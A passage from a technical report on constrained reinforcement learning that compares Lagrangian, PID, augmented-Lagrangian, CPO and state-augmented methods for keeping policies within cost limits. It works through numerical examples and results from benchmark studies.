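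PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add a multiplier to two standard algorithms that restrict how far the policy can change in one update. Each algorithm uses the combined advantage in place of the ordinary one and needs no other modification. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) used both as baselines. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) limits the distance between the old and new action probabilities. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) stops rewarding further change once an action's probability has moved by a set proportion, often 20%. With that limit, if replacing machine 3 has a probability of 10% and a positive combined advantage, the incentive to raise that probability ends at 12%.

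These algorithms are on-policy, so they discard each batch after using it. Off-policy versions keep past steps in a buffer and train on them repeatedly, which usually requires fewer new episodes. If the buffer stores r and c separately, the algorithm can recompute r − λc whenever λ changes. But the average cost of old episodes reflects earlier policies, so updating λ requires fresh episodes or a cost critic for the current policy.

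*A Constrained RL Approach for Cost-Efficient Delivery of Latency-Sensitive Applications* (Aygün, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) applies an off-policy method to a communication network. The aim is to minimise operating cost while a required share of packets arrives on time. One agent routes packets and others schedule them, and their decisions include a whole number of resource blocks for each link. The agents train for many episodes between multiplier updates, which gives the policy more time to adapt to each new value. In simulations, the method met the delivery targets even in cases where existing methods failed, and its operating cost was lower than that of methods that maximise throughput. The multiplier update in the paper's pseudocode has the opposite sign to the one in its equations, so code that followed the pseudocode would raise the multiplier when deliveries were on time and lower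 it when they were late.

### A convergence rate

Borkar's analysis shows what happens in the limit but not how long training takes. Ding and colleagues prove a rate for natural policy gradient primal-dual (NPG-PD). A natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much the action probabilities change. When each state has its own score for every action, the update multiplies probabilities:

π_new(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) exp(α(A_r(s, a) − λA_c(s, a))).

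At α = 0.1, the replacement's combined advantage of 3.5 in iteration 2 multiplies its probability by about 1.42, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The value of −2.5 in iteration 3 multiplies it by about 0.78.

With exact gradients and strict feasibility, the average shortfall in reward and the average excess cost after T iterations are both at most of order 1/√T, so halving the error takes four times as many iterations. When the algorithm must estimate gradients from episodes, the number of episodes grows as 1/ε⁴ for a target error of ε, so halving the error takes 16 times as many episodes. Neural networks and other restricted policies add an error that further training does not remove.

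The rate does not depend on the number of states or actions, but each iteration updates a score for every action, which for the crew means over a million scores per state.

The bound on cost applies to the average over all iterations:

max(0, (1/T) Σ (J_c(π_k) − d)) ≤ ε.

If the crew overspends by 100 in half the iterations and underspends by 100 in the rest, the left side is zero. The theorem therefore does not ensure that any particular policy, including the last one, meets the budget. Ding and colleagues note that other methods converge faster by training the policy in an inner loop for each λ, but that these methods often need more computation and are harder to tune.

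### Recomputing the multiplier at every update

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), the main subject of the paper by Achiam and colleagues, does not carry λ over from one iteration to the next. Starting from policy π_k, it looks for a nearby policy π that solves

maximise E[A_r(s, a)]

subject to J_c(π_k) + E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d and KL(π, π_k) ≤ δ.

These averages use states visited by π_k and actions chosen by π. KL divergence measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and δ sets the size of the trust region, within which the approximations should be accurate.

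CPO replaces reward and cost with straight-line approximations and the divergence with a quadratic one. The new parameters are then

θ_{k+1} = θ_k + (1/κ) H⁻¹(g − λb),

where g and b are the gradients of reward and cost, H describes how quickly the divergence grows in each direction, and κ is a second multiplier, for the trust region. With one cost limit, a formula gives λ and κ directly. If a policy is over budget, CPO can set a high λ immediately, while a primal-dual method has to raise it over many updates. If no step within the trust region meets the limit, CPO ignores reward for that update and only reduces cost.

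For an exact solution of the constrained step, Achiam and colleagues prove that

J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε_c / (1 − γ)²,

where ε_c is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. This guarantee can be very weak. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε_c = 1, it allows an excess of about 1,400, although costs of at most 1 per step can never add up to more than 100. The algorithm's approximations add further error.

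In tests with simulated robots, CPO brought costs almost directly to the limit, while a primal-dual method with the same trust region often overshot or undershot. Most of these tests used a modified cost that included the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state, which gave both methods earlier warning. Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020) note in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* that CPO also requires more computation per update. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, describes a variant of CPO that first takes a step for reward alone and then adjusts the policy to satisfy the constraint.

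### Safety Gym and later comparisons

The results were different on OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks. Ray and colleagues tested the algorithms on 18 environments whose layouts changed at random in every episode, so agents could not memorise a safe route. To their surprise, CPO performed poorly compared with PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian. Joshua Achiam co-wrote both the CPO paper and this benchmark, so unfamiliarity with CPO does not explain the result. He later worked on a Lagrangian method that steadies λ with PID control, a technique from engineering.

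That ranking is now mostly of historical interest because it compared early implementations on one set of continuous-control tasks. Both approaches remain standard baselines, and OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* includes CPO, RCPO and PID-Lagrangian methods in the same benchmark. The more recent tests by Tomilin and colleagues, described earlier, support the Lagrangian approach on safety but not on reward. There is much less evidence about how CPO and Lagrangian methods compare on large discrete action sets.

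### Violations during training

Primal-dual methods learn how heavily to penalize violations partly by committing them. Satija and colleagues note that RCPO guarantees constraint satisfaction only for the final policy, not for the policies it uses during training. This may be acceptable in a simulator, but a crew that trained in a real factory would spend real money.

Ray and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the cost rate, the average cost per step over all of training. Suppose one agent incurs a cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode throughout training, while another incurs 100 per episode for the first half and 25 for the second. Both finish with the same cost per episode, but their cost rates are 0.025 and 0.0625.

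Satija and colleagues propose a method that can keep the policy within the cost limit throughout training. A second value function estimates the cost incurred before reaching each state, and the policy may choose only actions whose expected future cost fits within what remains. The guarantee requires a feasible starting policy and very small updates. In an episode of 100 steps with costs of at most 1 per step, a policy that is 10 units below its limit may shift at most 0.05% of its probability in any state per update. The permitted change shrinks to zero as the policy approaches the limit. The restriction on actions is also stricter than the original limit, so the final policy may earn less reward than the best feasible one.

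## Why the multiplier oscillates and what steadies it

The primal-dual update adds η(J_c(π) − d) to λ at every iteration. As long as λ stays above zero, it is a running total of past violations:

λ_k = λ_0 + η Σ (J_c(π_i) − d), summed over all iterations i up to k.

The multiplier λ rises for as long as the crew overspends, so it peaks just as spending returns to the limit. The high λ then pushes spending below the limit. Because λ falls only while the crew underspends, the crew is still spending too little when λ returns to its correct value. λ therefore keeps falling, and the crew eventually overspends again.

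### A cycle in numbers

Suppose the correct multiplier is 1.5, the limit is 300 and η = 0.005. Each iteration measures the cost, corrects λ and then updates the policy. The policy update lowers the cost by 200(λ − 1.5), so the cost rises when λ is below 1.5. The multiplier starts at 1.5 and the cost at 400.

| Iteration | Measured cost | Corrected λ | Resulting change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 2.0 | −100 |
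| 2 | 300 | 2.0 | −100 |
| 3 | 200 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 200 | 1.0 | +100 |
| 5 | 300 | 1.0 | +100 |
| 6 | 400 | 1.5 | 0 |

Iteration 7 repeats iteration 1, so training never settles. The cost equals its limit at iterations 2 and 5, but λ is too high at one and too low at the other. If the policy update used the previous λ, as in the last section's pseudocode, the swings would grow by about 41% per iteration until the cost reached zero.

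Let x be the excess cost, y the error in λ, and b the policy's response to that error (200 in the example). For small steps, x changes at rate −by and y changes at rate ηx. Combining the two gives

d²x/dt² = −ηb x,

which also describes a weight bouncing on a spring without friction. One cycle takes about 2π/√(ηb) iterations. If the cycle starts because λ is wrong by y_0, the cost swings by y_0 √(b/η) on either side of the limit. Quadrupling η therefore halves both the length of the cycle and the size of the swing in cost.

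Most real problems have some friction. For a policy with parameters θ and a constraint that must hold with equality, the corresponding equation is

θ̈ + Aθ̇ + η(J_c − d)∇J_c = 0, with A = −∇²J_r + λ∇²J_c,

where dots denote rates of change during training. The matrix A measures the curvature of the Lagrangian and acts as friction. Platt and Barr showed in 1988 that training converges to a solution that meets the constraint if A is positive definite, though it may oscillate on the way. When several actions tie, the Lagrangian can be flat between them and supply no friction, a case that the next section covers.

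Friction also explains why convergence proofs require a slow multiplier. Friction of strength a adds a term a dx/dt to the spring equation, and the oscillation disappears once η is below a²/(4b). However, when η is very small, recovering from a violation takes at least roughly a/(ηb) iterations, and the policy violates the constraint throughout.

### Adding friction with PID control

Engineers use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control to hold a quantity such as a furnace's temperature at a target. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the ordinary multiplier update is the integral part of such a controller, and add the other two parts. If J_k is the cost measured at iteration k, their rule is

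I_k = max(0, I_{k−1} + J_k − d)

λ_k = max(0, K_P(J_k − d) + K_I I_k + K_D max(0, J_k − J_{k−1})).

With K_P = K_D = 0 this is the ordinary update. The integral term keeps λ positive when the cost is exactly at the limit. Without it, λ would fall to zero there and the cost would rise again.

The proportional term raises λ as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and removes that increase as the cost falls. With K_P = K_I = 0.005 in the example, λ takes the values 2.5, 1.0 and 1.5, while the cost goes from 400 to 200 to 300 and stays there. These gains happen to suit the example perfectly, and a real task would take longer to settle. In the equation for θ, the proportional term adds K_P ∇J_c ∇J_cᵀ to A. This added damping acts only on policy changes that alter the cost, and it is never negative.

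The derivative term reacts to rising costs before they reach the limit. With K_D = 0.005, a cost increase from 200 to 260 adds 0.3 to λ, although the crew is still 40 under budget. The rule ignores falling costs so that it does not slow their decline. Stooke and colleagues warn that derivative control may be unstable, and smooth both added terms because cost estimates are noisy.

Their experiments use simulated robots with continuous actions. In one task, a four-legged robot had to press buttons while avoiding hazards. With K_I = 0.01 alone, its cost oscillated at all four cost limits, which ranged from 50 to 200, and adding K_P = 1 damped the oscillations. A fast integral term (K_I = 0.1) also removed the oscillations, but λ then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. Across four tasks, proportional control reduced the total violation during training whenever K_I was below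 0.1. Adding the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

The right gains, like η, depend on the units of reward and cost, so Stooke and colleagues rescale the cost gradient to match the length of the reward gradient. With this rescaling, learning on a simple navigation task was nearly identical whether they multiplied rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

### The augmented Lagrangian

An older remedy from constrained optimisation adds a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian:

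L_β(π, λ) = J_r(π) − [max(0, λ + β(J_c(π) − d))² − λ²] / (2β).

While the expression inside the maximum is positive, this equals the ordinary Lagrangian minus (β/2)(J_c − d)². The effective multiplier on the cost is then λ + β(J_c − d), which has the same form as integral plus proportional control. Stooke and colleagues argue that the quadratic penalty adds a curvature term that their method avoids, but their λ already includes the proportional part, so the two equations for θ are the same when β = K_P. In practice the methods differ because a PID controller holds λ fixed during each policy update, whereas the penalty changes as the policy's cost changes.

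Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, nearly solve the policy problem for the current λ, and then update

λ ← λ + (β/2) max(J_c(π) − d, −λ/β).

This can at most halve λ in one step, however far the cost is below the limit. In the earlier example with a risky and a safe action, with β = 1 and λ starting at 0, the best probabilities of the risky action in successive iterations are 1, 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. They approach the correct 0.4 without overshooting, while λ approaches 1. At λ = 1, the quadratic penalty makes the 40% policy the only optimum, which the ordinary Lagrangian does not.

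A larger β enforces the limit more strongly but makes the policy problem harder to solve numerically. It is also no longer an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, because the weight on cost depends on the policy's own total cost. The problem is still concave in the occupancy measure, which the convergence proof uses. The proof covers finite state and action sets, including the case of log-linear policies, which score each action with a weighted sum of given features. For continuous-control tasks, Lu and colleagues report only experimental results, which were comparable to those of PPO-Lagrangian and CPO.

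### Making the final policy converge

The 1/√T guarantee of Ding and colleagues covers only the average over all iterations, so to use it a crew would have to store every policy and draw one at random. In the six-iteration cycle, the average cost is exactly 300, but the crew has a one-in-three chance of drawing a policy with a cost of 400. Designers normally deploy the last iterate instead, which is the policy at the end of training.

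In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu and colleagues prove results for the final policy by regularising both sides of the problem. The bonus for randomness mentioned earlier, here with weight τ, makes the best policy change gradually as λ changes. A second term, with weight μ, pulls the multiplier towards zero:

λ ← (1 − ημ)λ + η(J_c(π) − d), kept between 0 and an upper bound from strict feasibility.

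Both terms shift the solution slightly, so they must shrink along with the target error ε. But with a smaller τ, the best policy changes more sharply with λ, so the multiplier must be updated in smaller steps. This is one reason why greater accuracy takes more computation. The table below gives bounds on the number of policy-gradient evaluations, omitting logarithmic factors.

| Method | Evaluations for error ε | Increase when ε is halved |
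|---|---|---|
| Augmented Lagrangian | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times |
| Regularised, one policy update per multiplier update | 1/ε⁵ | 32 times |
| The same, starting close to the best policy for the first λ | 1/ε^3.5 | about 11 times |
| Regularised, policy nearly solved for each λ | 1/ε² | 4 times |

If a method makes K policy updates for each multiplier update and starts close to the best policy for the first λ, the exponent is 2 + 3/2^K. Increasing K from 1 to 2 reduces it from 3.5 to 2.75. All the regularised versions finish with more policy updates at the final λ.

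These are worst-case bounds for finite states and actions, and they do not predict how long a neural network will take to train. All four assume strict feasibility. The augmented Lagrangian result also requires every state to have a positive probability of being the first. For the maintenance crew, this means a run could begin with any combination of machine conditions. The regularised methods do not need this assumption. Their 1/ε^3.5 bound extends to log-linear policies if the features can represent action values to within an error of order ε⁴.

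Optimistic updates offer another route to last-iterate convergence. They predict the next cost by assuming that the latest change will repeat, which replaces J_k with 2J_k − J_{k−1}:

λ ← λ + η(J_k − d) + η(J_k − J_{k−1}).

The last term sums over iterations to ηJ_k plus a constant, so an optimistic multiplier is a PID multiplier with K_P = K_I = η and K_D = 0 as long as λ stays positive. This is what stopped the cycle in the example. ReLOAD (2023) makes the policy update optimistic as well. Lu and colleagues list it as converging in the last iterate, without a specified rate. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* gives a much faster bound for an optimistic method, of order ln(1/ε), but only for a single constraint and with constants that may be unbounded. A later section returns to optimistic updates for language models.

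### Correcting for a steep or flat constraint

The right strength for a penalty also depends on how strongly the policy's parameters affect its cost. Where this effect is strong, a small change in the parameters can take the policy well past the cost limit. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) introduces constraint-sensitive policy optimization, which adjusts for this sensitivity.

Let g = J_c(π) − d be the current violation. To a first approximation, the smallest change in parameters that removes it is

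Δθ = −g ∇g / ‖∇g‖².

CSPO aims to remove only a fraction α of the violation, because gradient estimates are noisy. Its effective multiplier is

λ + α max(0, g) / ‖∇g‖².

For a violation of 50 and α = 0.3, the correction is 0.15 if the gradient has length 10 and 0.6 if it has length 5. The correction is zero whenever the policy is within its limit, so it doesn't change the solutions of the original problem, but it also helps only with overspending. If λ is too high and the crew is underspending, λ still falls at its usual pace.

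Belouadah and colleagues tested CSPO on nine continuous-control tasks with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds (separate runs with different random numbers). CSPO's average cost was below the limit on all nine. On a one-legged hopper, it earned a reward of 1,692, against 607 for PPO-Lagrangian. On a running robot called HalfCheetah, it earned 2,008, less than the 2,798 earned by a PID method that also met the limit.

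An earlier method that adds a quadratic penalty without the gradient scaling came close to CSPO on one navigation task, scoring 23.1 against 23.8, so much of the benefit there may come from the penalty. The scaling slows recovery where the cost is steep. On a humanoid robot, CSPO took 6.2 training epochs to get back within the cost limit from steep regions, compared with 2.3 from flat ones. Belouadah and colleagues add that CSPO depends on accurate cost gradients, which are hard to estimate when costs are rare or change abruptly.

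### Smoothing a multiplier that jumps

For a fixed policy, the λ that minimises the Lagrangian jumps from 0 to its upper bound, λ_max, as the policy's cost c rises past the limit d. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) aim to remove this jump in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The ordinary gradient update moves λ only a small distance at a time, which avoids the jump, but λ can still oscillate.

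Structural Dual Adaptation (SDLA) chooses λ afresh for each batch of runs. If R and C are the discounted reward and cost of a run, it minimises

τ log E[exp((R − λC)/τ)] + λ(d − c) + λ²/(2β).

The solution is unique and varies continuously with the data. When it lies strictly between 0 and λ_max, it satisfies

λ = β(c + m(λ) − d),

where m(λ) is an average cost that gives more weight to runs with a high R − λC. If every run costs the same, m equals c and the formula becomes λ = β(2c − d). With d = 25 and β = 0.1, λ is zero up to a cost of 12.5, then rises to 1.5 at a cost of 20 and 2.5 at the limit. The penalty therefore starts well before any violation.

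SDLA has no integral term, so a lasting violation does not keep raising the multiplier. If a task needed a multiplier of 5, the cost in this example would settle at 37.5, 50% over the limit. Yu and colleagues prove a bound on such violations and show that the method reaches the constrained optimum for a particular value of β, but that value depends on the optimal multiplier, which is unknown before training. They also prove convergence for finite state and action spaces with an entropy bonus, provided that neither the policy nor the multiplier is too sensitive to changes in the other.

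In tests on two continuous-control tasks, SDLA exceeded the limit in 6.7% of training updates on a four-legged robot called Ant, compared with 38.7% for PPO-Lagrangian, and in 13.0% on a two-legged walker, compared with 41.7%. On Ant, the average change in λ per update was more than ten times larger with SDLA (0.0865 against 0.0075), so a steady cost does not require a steady multiplier. Starting the penalty early does not account for the whole improvement, because a variant with a fixed centre, which also began penalising at half the limit if all runs cost the same, exceeded the limit in 24.8% of updates on Ant. Final costs on Ant stayed below 25 for all six values of β that Yu and colleagues tried, so the lack of an integral term caused no visible harm.

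They also tested SDLA on HASARD, a suite in which agents act on first-person images. It was the only method to stay within the cost budget in all 18 settings. The size of the reward gains is harder to interpret. In one setting, SDLA earned 19.46, while unconstrained PPO earned 9.68. Differences in training may have contributed to this gap, since the baseline results came from archived runs and better use of the cost budget cannot explain a reward above the unconstrained one.

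### Update rules across cost limits

Most of these experiments test each task at a single cost limit. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) shows why this can mislead, using eight continuous-action Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Four involve steering a small robot around hazards, and the other four running as fast as possible under a speed constraint.

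On each task they first trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. They then compared three methods at two cost limits per task: the fixed multiplier that best matched the limit, the gradient update, and a PID update with K_D = 0, which is PI control. With ten seeds each, the eight tasks took 8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 runs of 35 million steps. The table gives the average return over the last 5% of training, with the average cost in brackets.

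| Task | Limit | Fixed λ | Gradient | PI | Best within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 43.4 (3.9) | 42.4 (9.6) | 41.3 (4.1) | Fixed |
| Circle | 25 | 45.2 (4.8) | 41.8 (19.9) | 46.1 (23.4) | PI |
| Goal | 10 | 5.8 (8.5) | 6.6 (9.1) | 22.3 (27.5) | Gradient |
| Goal | 25 | 23.8 (25.5) | 22.8 (25.5) | 24.7 (30.8) | None |
| Button | 10 | 0.3 (11.4) | 0.5 (7.8) | 3.8 (15.6) | Gradient |
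| Button | 25 | 3.8 (14.1) | 5.6 (26.7) | 5.4 (24.9) | PI |
| Push | 10 | 0.9 (11.9) | 0.6 (8.9) | 2.0 (10.7) | Gradient |
| Push | 25 | 5.0 (28.1) | 4.4 (25.4) | 5.5 (20.4) | PI |
| Hopper | 25 | 1,292 (6.3) | 1,683 (24.5) | 1,444 (26.6) | Gradient |
| Hopper | 400 | 1,980 (428.9) | 1,683 (357.8) | 1,713 (347.5) | PI |
| Walker2d | 25 | 2,669 (3.0) | 3,128 (22.6) | 3,132 (29.8) | Gradient |
| Walker2d | 400 | 4,334 (410.2) | 3,400 (381.7) | 4,089 (417.8) | Gradient |
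| HalfCheetah | 25 | 2,862 (4.8) | 2,746 (22.3) | 2,965 (16.8) | PI |
| HalfCheetah | 400 | 4,089 (283.8) | 2,940 (315.4) | 3,366 (387.0) | Fixed |
| Ant | 25 | −2,602 (0.5) | 3,387 (27.8) | 3,332 (18.6) | PI |
| Ant | 400 | 4,023 (506.3) | 2,727 (323.5) | 2,204 (376.7) | Gradient |

The gradient update did best in seven of the 16 cases, PI control in six and the fixed multiplier in two. In the remaining case, Goal at a limit of 25, every method exceeded the limit. The ranking changed with the limit even on the same task. Of the four steering tasks, the gradient update did best on three at a limit of 10 and on none at 25, where PI control did best on three. The gradient update exceeded the limit in four cases, by at most 2.8 units. PI control exceeded it in seven, and on Goal at a limit of 10 its cost was almost three times the limit.

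Spoor and colleagues link the changes in ranking to how much return an extra unit of allowed cost brings, which they estimated from the runs with fixed multipliers. On Circle, return rises steeply up to a cost of about 20 and then levels off, while on Button it rises at a roughly constant rate. On Hopper, the curve is steep below 25, flatter up to 300 and then steep again. The best achievable return is a concave function of the cost limit, as shown earlier, so its curve cannot steepen as the limit rises. The Hopper result must therefore partly reflect imperfect training, a restricted class of policies or the smoothing of the curves.

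The comparison is weak evidence against PID control because Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting, K_P = K_I = 0.0001. Equal gains stopped the six-iteration cycle above, but in the spring model they provide only about 3% of the friction needed to stop a cycle of 100 iterations. Stooke and colleagues set K_P to 100 times K_I in their buttons experiment.

Other results are also mixed. In the archived HASARD runs, a PID method earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian in all 18 settings and met the budget in nine, while PPO-Lagrangian met it in three. In tests by Belouadah and colleagues, PID control did much better than PPO-Lagrangian on HalfCheetah but earned 6.4 on a navigation task where PPO-Lagrangian earned 21.8.

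Results also varied widely between seeds. On HalfCheetah with a limit of 400, the fixed multiplier had an average cost of 284 and a standard deviation of 428. A method that meets the limit on average can therefore still produce individual policies that exceed it. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing every method at several limits, and suggest possibly training with a stricter limit than the final policy must meet.

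## When several actions tie at the optimal multiplier

The oscillations in the last section arose because the policy took time to respond to λ, but an agent that responds instantly and perfectly can oscillate too. In the earlier example, the risky and safe actions tie at the optimal multiplier, λ* = 1, so every mixture of the two maximises the Lagrangian. This includes always taking the risky action, whose cost is 2.5 times the limit of 0.4, and never taking it, which earns no reward.

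### A greedy agent in the example

Suppose the agent always picks the action with the higher penalised reward, so it picks the risky action when λ is below 1 and the safe action when λ is above 1. It updates λ after every choice with step size 0.1. A risky choice raises λ by 0.1 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.06, and a safe choice lowers it by 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04.

| Round | λ | Choice | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|
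| 1 | 0.97 | Risky | 1.03 |
| 2 | 1.03 | Safe | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.99 | Risky | 1.05 |
| 4 | 1.05 | Safe | 1.01 |
| 5 | 1.01 | Safe | 0.97 |

Round 6 repeats round 1. The agent takes the risk in two rounds out of five, which is the correct 40%, although each policy it uses takes the risk either always or never. The update rule forces this share. If the agent makes N risky choices in n rounds, λ changes by 0.1(N − 0.4n). Since λ stays between 0.97 and 1.05, N never differs from 0.4n by more than 0.8.

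A smaller step size keeps λ closer to 1, but the agent still switches between the same two policies. Whenever training stops, the final policy either breaks the limit or earns no reward.

Some practical methods for discrete actions choose greedily in this way. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) trains an agent called SafeDSR to predict the future reward Q and future cost K of each of four moves on a grid. The agent picks the move with the highest Q − λK, except for the 25% of moves it makes at random to explore, and updates λ after every episode. The paper states that the Lagrangian approach is guaranteed to reach the optimal policy with unlimited data because the duality gap is zero. The greedy agent above is a counterexample, since a zero gap means that the dual problem has the correct optimal value but does not guarantee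 that the greedy policy is optimal.

Girstl and colleagues did not test for ties in their experiments. With a cost budget of 5, SafeDSR reached the goal within budget in over 60% of episodes in a two-room grid and over 30% in a three-room grid, where no other method matched it. In a single room it succeeded in about 70%, compared with more than 80% for PID methods. The researchers tuned SafeDSR but ran the outside baselines with default settings, and they think SafeDSR's many random moves explain much of its advantage.

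### Why discrete actions make ties common

The argument for complementary slackness also shows that the best feasible policy maximises the Lagrangian at λ*. Other policies may maximise it too, and *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) explains why such ties should be common. For a fixed λ, the penalised problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, so at least one deterministic policy is optimal for it. If every solution of the constrained problem has to randomise, a deterministic policy that is optimal at λ* cannot be one of those solutions, so it must tie with them.

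With finitely many states and actions, there are only finitely many deterministic policies, and so only finitely many possible costs. A limit taken from a budget will rarely equal one of them. The maintenance crew cannot replace 40% of a machine to meet its limit, whereas a robot with continuous actions can often meet its limit by running slightly slower.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example with three regions, R0, R1 and R2. From R0 the agent must move to R1 or R2, and from either of those it can stay or return to R0. It must maximize its time in R0 while spending at least a third of its time in each of R1 and R2. In this report's convention, each step spent outside R1 has a cost of 1, and the average cost can be at most 2/3. The same applies to R2. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time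 in each region.

Apart from constants, the penalised reward is 1 in R0, λ_1 in R1 and λ_2 in R2.

| Multipliers | Best response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Return to R0 at every opportunity | R1 and R2 share half the time but need two thirds |
| λ_1 above 1 and above λ_2 | Stay in R1 | No time in R2 |
| λ_2 above 1 and above λ_1 | Stay in R2 | No time in R1 |
| Both equal to 1 | Any policy | Anything from fully compliant to useless |

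The optimal multipliers are λ_1 = λ_2 = 1, but they do not determine which action to take. No fixed penalty weights can single out the right policy either, because they lead to the same penalised rewards.

### Mixing policies and adding randomness

One remedy is to draw at random from stored policies, as described in the last section. With m limits, m + 1 policies suffice, so two are enough for a single limit. Suppose two of the crew's policies tie at λ*, one with an expected cost of 420 and the other of 260. Drawing the first with probability 25% gives an expected cost of exactly 300, and the mixture is optimal because it also maximises the Lagrangian.

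The crew must keep the policy it draws for the whole run, because averaging the action probabilities in each state can give a different result, as the example with two doors showed. The mixture also meets the limit only across runs, since a quarter of them use a policy that overspends by 120 on average. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that averaging the parameters of neural networks is not the same as averaging the policies. A single network that behaves like the average is hard to find, and storing every set of parameters is impractical.

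The bonus for randomness from the last section, called an entropy bonus, removes the tie instead. With weight τ, the best probability of the risky action is

p = 1 / (1 + exp((λ − 1)/τ)).

Each λ now has one best policy, and at τ = 0.1 the 40% policy corresponds to λ ≈ 1.04. If the agent updates λ from its expected cost with step size 0.1, each update near the solution reduces the error in λ by 24%. At τ = 0.01, each update with the same step size reverses the sign of the error and makes it 40% larger, so the oscillation returns.

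A larger τ is more stable but can reduce reward more. The loss is at most τ ln(n) / (1 − γ), where n is the number of actions. This bound is ten times as large for the crew's 1,048,576 joint actions as for a single machine's four options. The augmented Lagrangian from the last section also breaks the tie in the example. A later section covers a related remedy for language models, a penalty on distance from a reference policy.

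### Letting the multiplier run at deployment

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept the switching and use it. In their method, A-CRL, the policy receives λ as an input alongside the state. During training, the algorithm samples many values of λ and teaches the policy the best response to each. At deployment the network's parameters stay fixed, but λ keeps moving. The agent acts for T_0 steps with the current multiplier and then updates it:

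λ_{k+1} = max(0, λ_k + (η/T_0) Σ (c(s_t, a_t) − d)).

Here d is a limit on the average cost per step. While λ stays above zero, it is again a running total of past excess cost, so it acts as a memory. An agent in the three-region example could meet its requirements without randomness by repeating R0, R1, R1, R0, R2, R2. To do this, it must know which region it has neglected, and the multipliers provide this information.

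The guarantee has a short proof for one constraint. Let r_k be the average reward in period k, g_k the average excess cost, B a bound on the size of g_k, and v the best average reward of a feasible policy. The update gives

λ_{k+1}² ≤ λ_k² + 2ηλ_k g_k + η²B².

The policy maximises the Lagrangian at λ_k, so by weak duality r_k − λ_k g_k is on average at least v. Replacing λ_k g_k with the larger r_k − v and summing over all periods from λ_0 = 0 shows that

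long-run average reward ≥ v − ηB²/2.

In the risky-and-safe example, with η = 0.1 and B = 0.6, the agent can lose at most 0.018. The average excess cost over K periods is at most λ_K/(ηK), which goes to zero as long as λ_K grows more slowly than K. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use strict feasibility to prove that the long-run average cost meets the limit with probability 1. They also assume that each period's average cost is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run cost, which they relax in an appendix.

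The guarantee covers the whole sequence of actions, so it does not apply if someone stops the update and deploys the current policy alone. It is also of little use for short tasks, which end before the excesses can cancel out.

In the three-region task, A-CRL switched between leaving R1 immediately and staying there, and spent one third of its time in R1 on average. A primal-dual method also switched, but it had to relearn its behaviour each time. In one instance, λ_1 passed 1 at about rollout 382,000, but the policy did not change until about rollout 390,000. In a harder test, an agent with continuous movements had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements, though the requirements left half the agent's time free.

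### Tracking the budget instead

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, argue that putting the multiplier in the state is unnecessary, because the agent can track its accumulated cost directly. Their method adds the remaining budget z to the state, starting at z = d, and updates it by

z ← (z − c)/γ.

The modified task replaces the ordinary reward with a large fixed penalty once the remaining budget z is negative, and any standard algorithm can train on it. They add that λ is a less intuitive measure of risk than z, and they doubt that A-CRL trains a policy that meets the constraint with probability 1.

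Sootla and colleagues are right that λ is little more than a record of past cost. But Sauté RL requires every episode to stay within its budget, while A-CRL limits a long-run average. If each choice in the risky-and-safe example were an episode with a budget of 0.4, Sauté RL would rule out the risky action and earn nothing, whereas A-CRL would take the risky action 40% of the time. Sauté RL is the more direct method when the budget must hold in every run, but it does not replace A-CRL when occasional excesses are acceptable as long as later savings offset them.

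Another advantage, according to Sootla and colleagues, is that one trained policy can serve many budgets. A-CRL should also allow this, because d affects only the update of λ, not the best response to a given λ.

### Dividing regions among robots

Moving multipliers can also coordinate several agents. In *Multi-agent assignment via state augmented reinforcement learning*, Agorio, Van Alen and colleagues (2024) consider N robots that must monitor more than N regions. At least one robot must be in region m for a fraction c_m of the time. There is no other reward, so λ = 0 is an optimal set of multipliers, at which every policy ties.

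Each robot observes only its own position and the multipliers, so its policy stays small however large the team is. The robots train together with shared random multipliers λ that stay fixed during each episode. At deployment, a region's multiplier rises while the region is empty and falls while a robot is there. Neglected regions therefore gain priority, and the robots rotate among the regions without observing their teammates' positions.

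To update λ, however, every robot needs a record of which regions were occupied. For each region and time step, a robot starts with a 1 if it was there and a 0 otherwise. In each round of communication, it replaces this value with the highest among its own and its neighbours'. In a fixed, connected network, every robot has the correct values after at most as many rounds as there are links between the two most distant robots.

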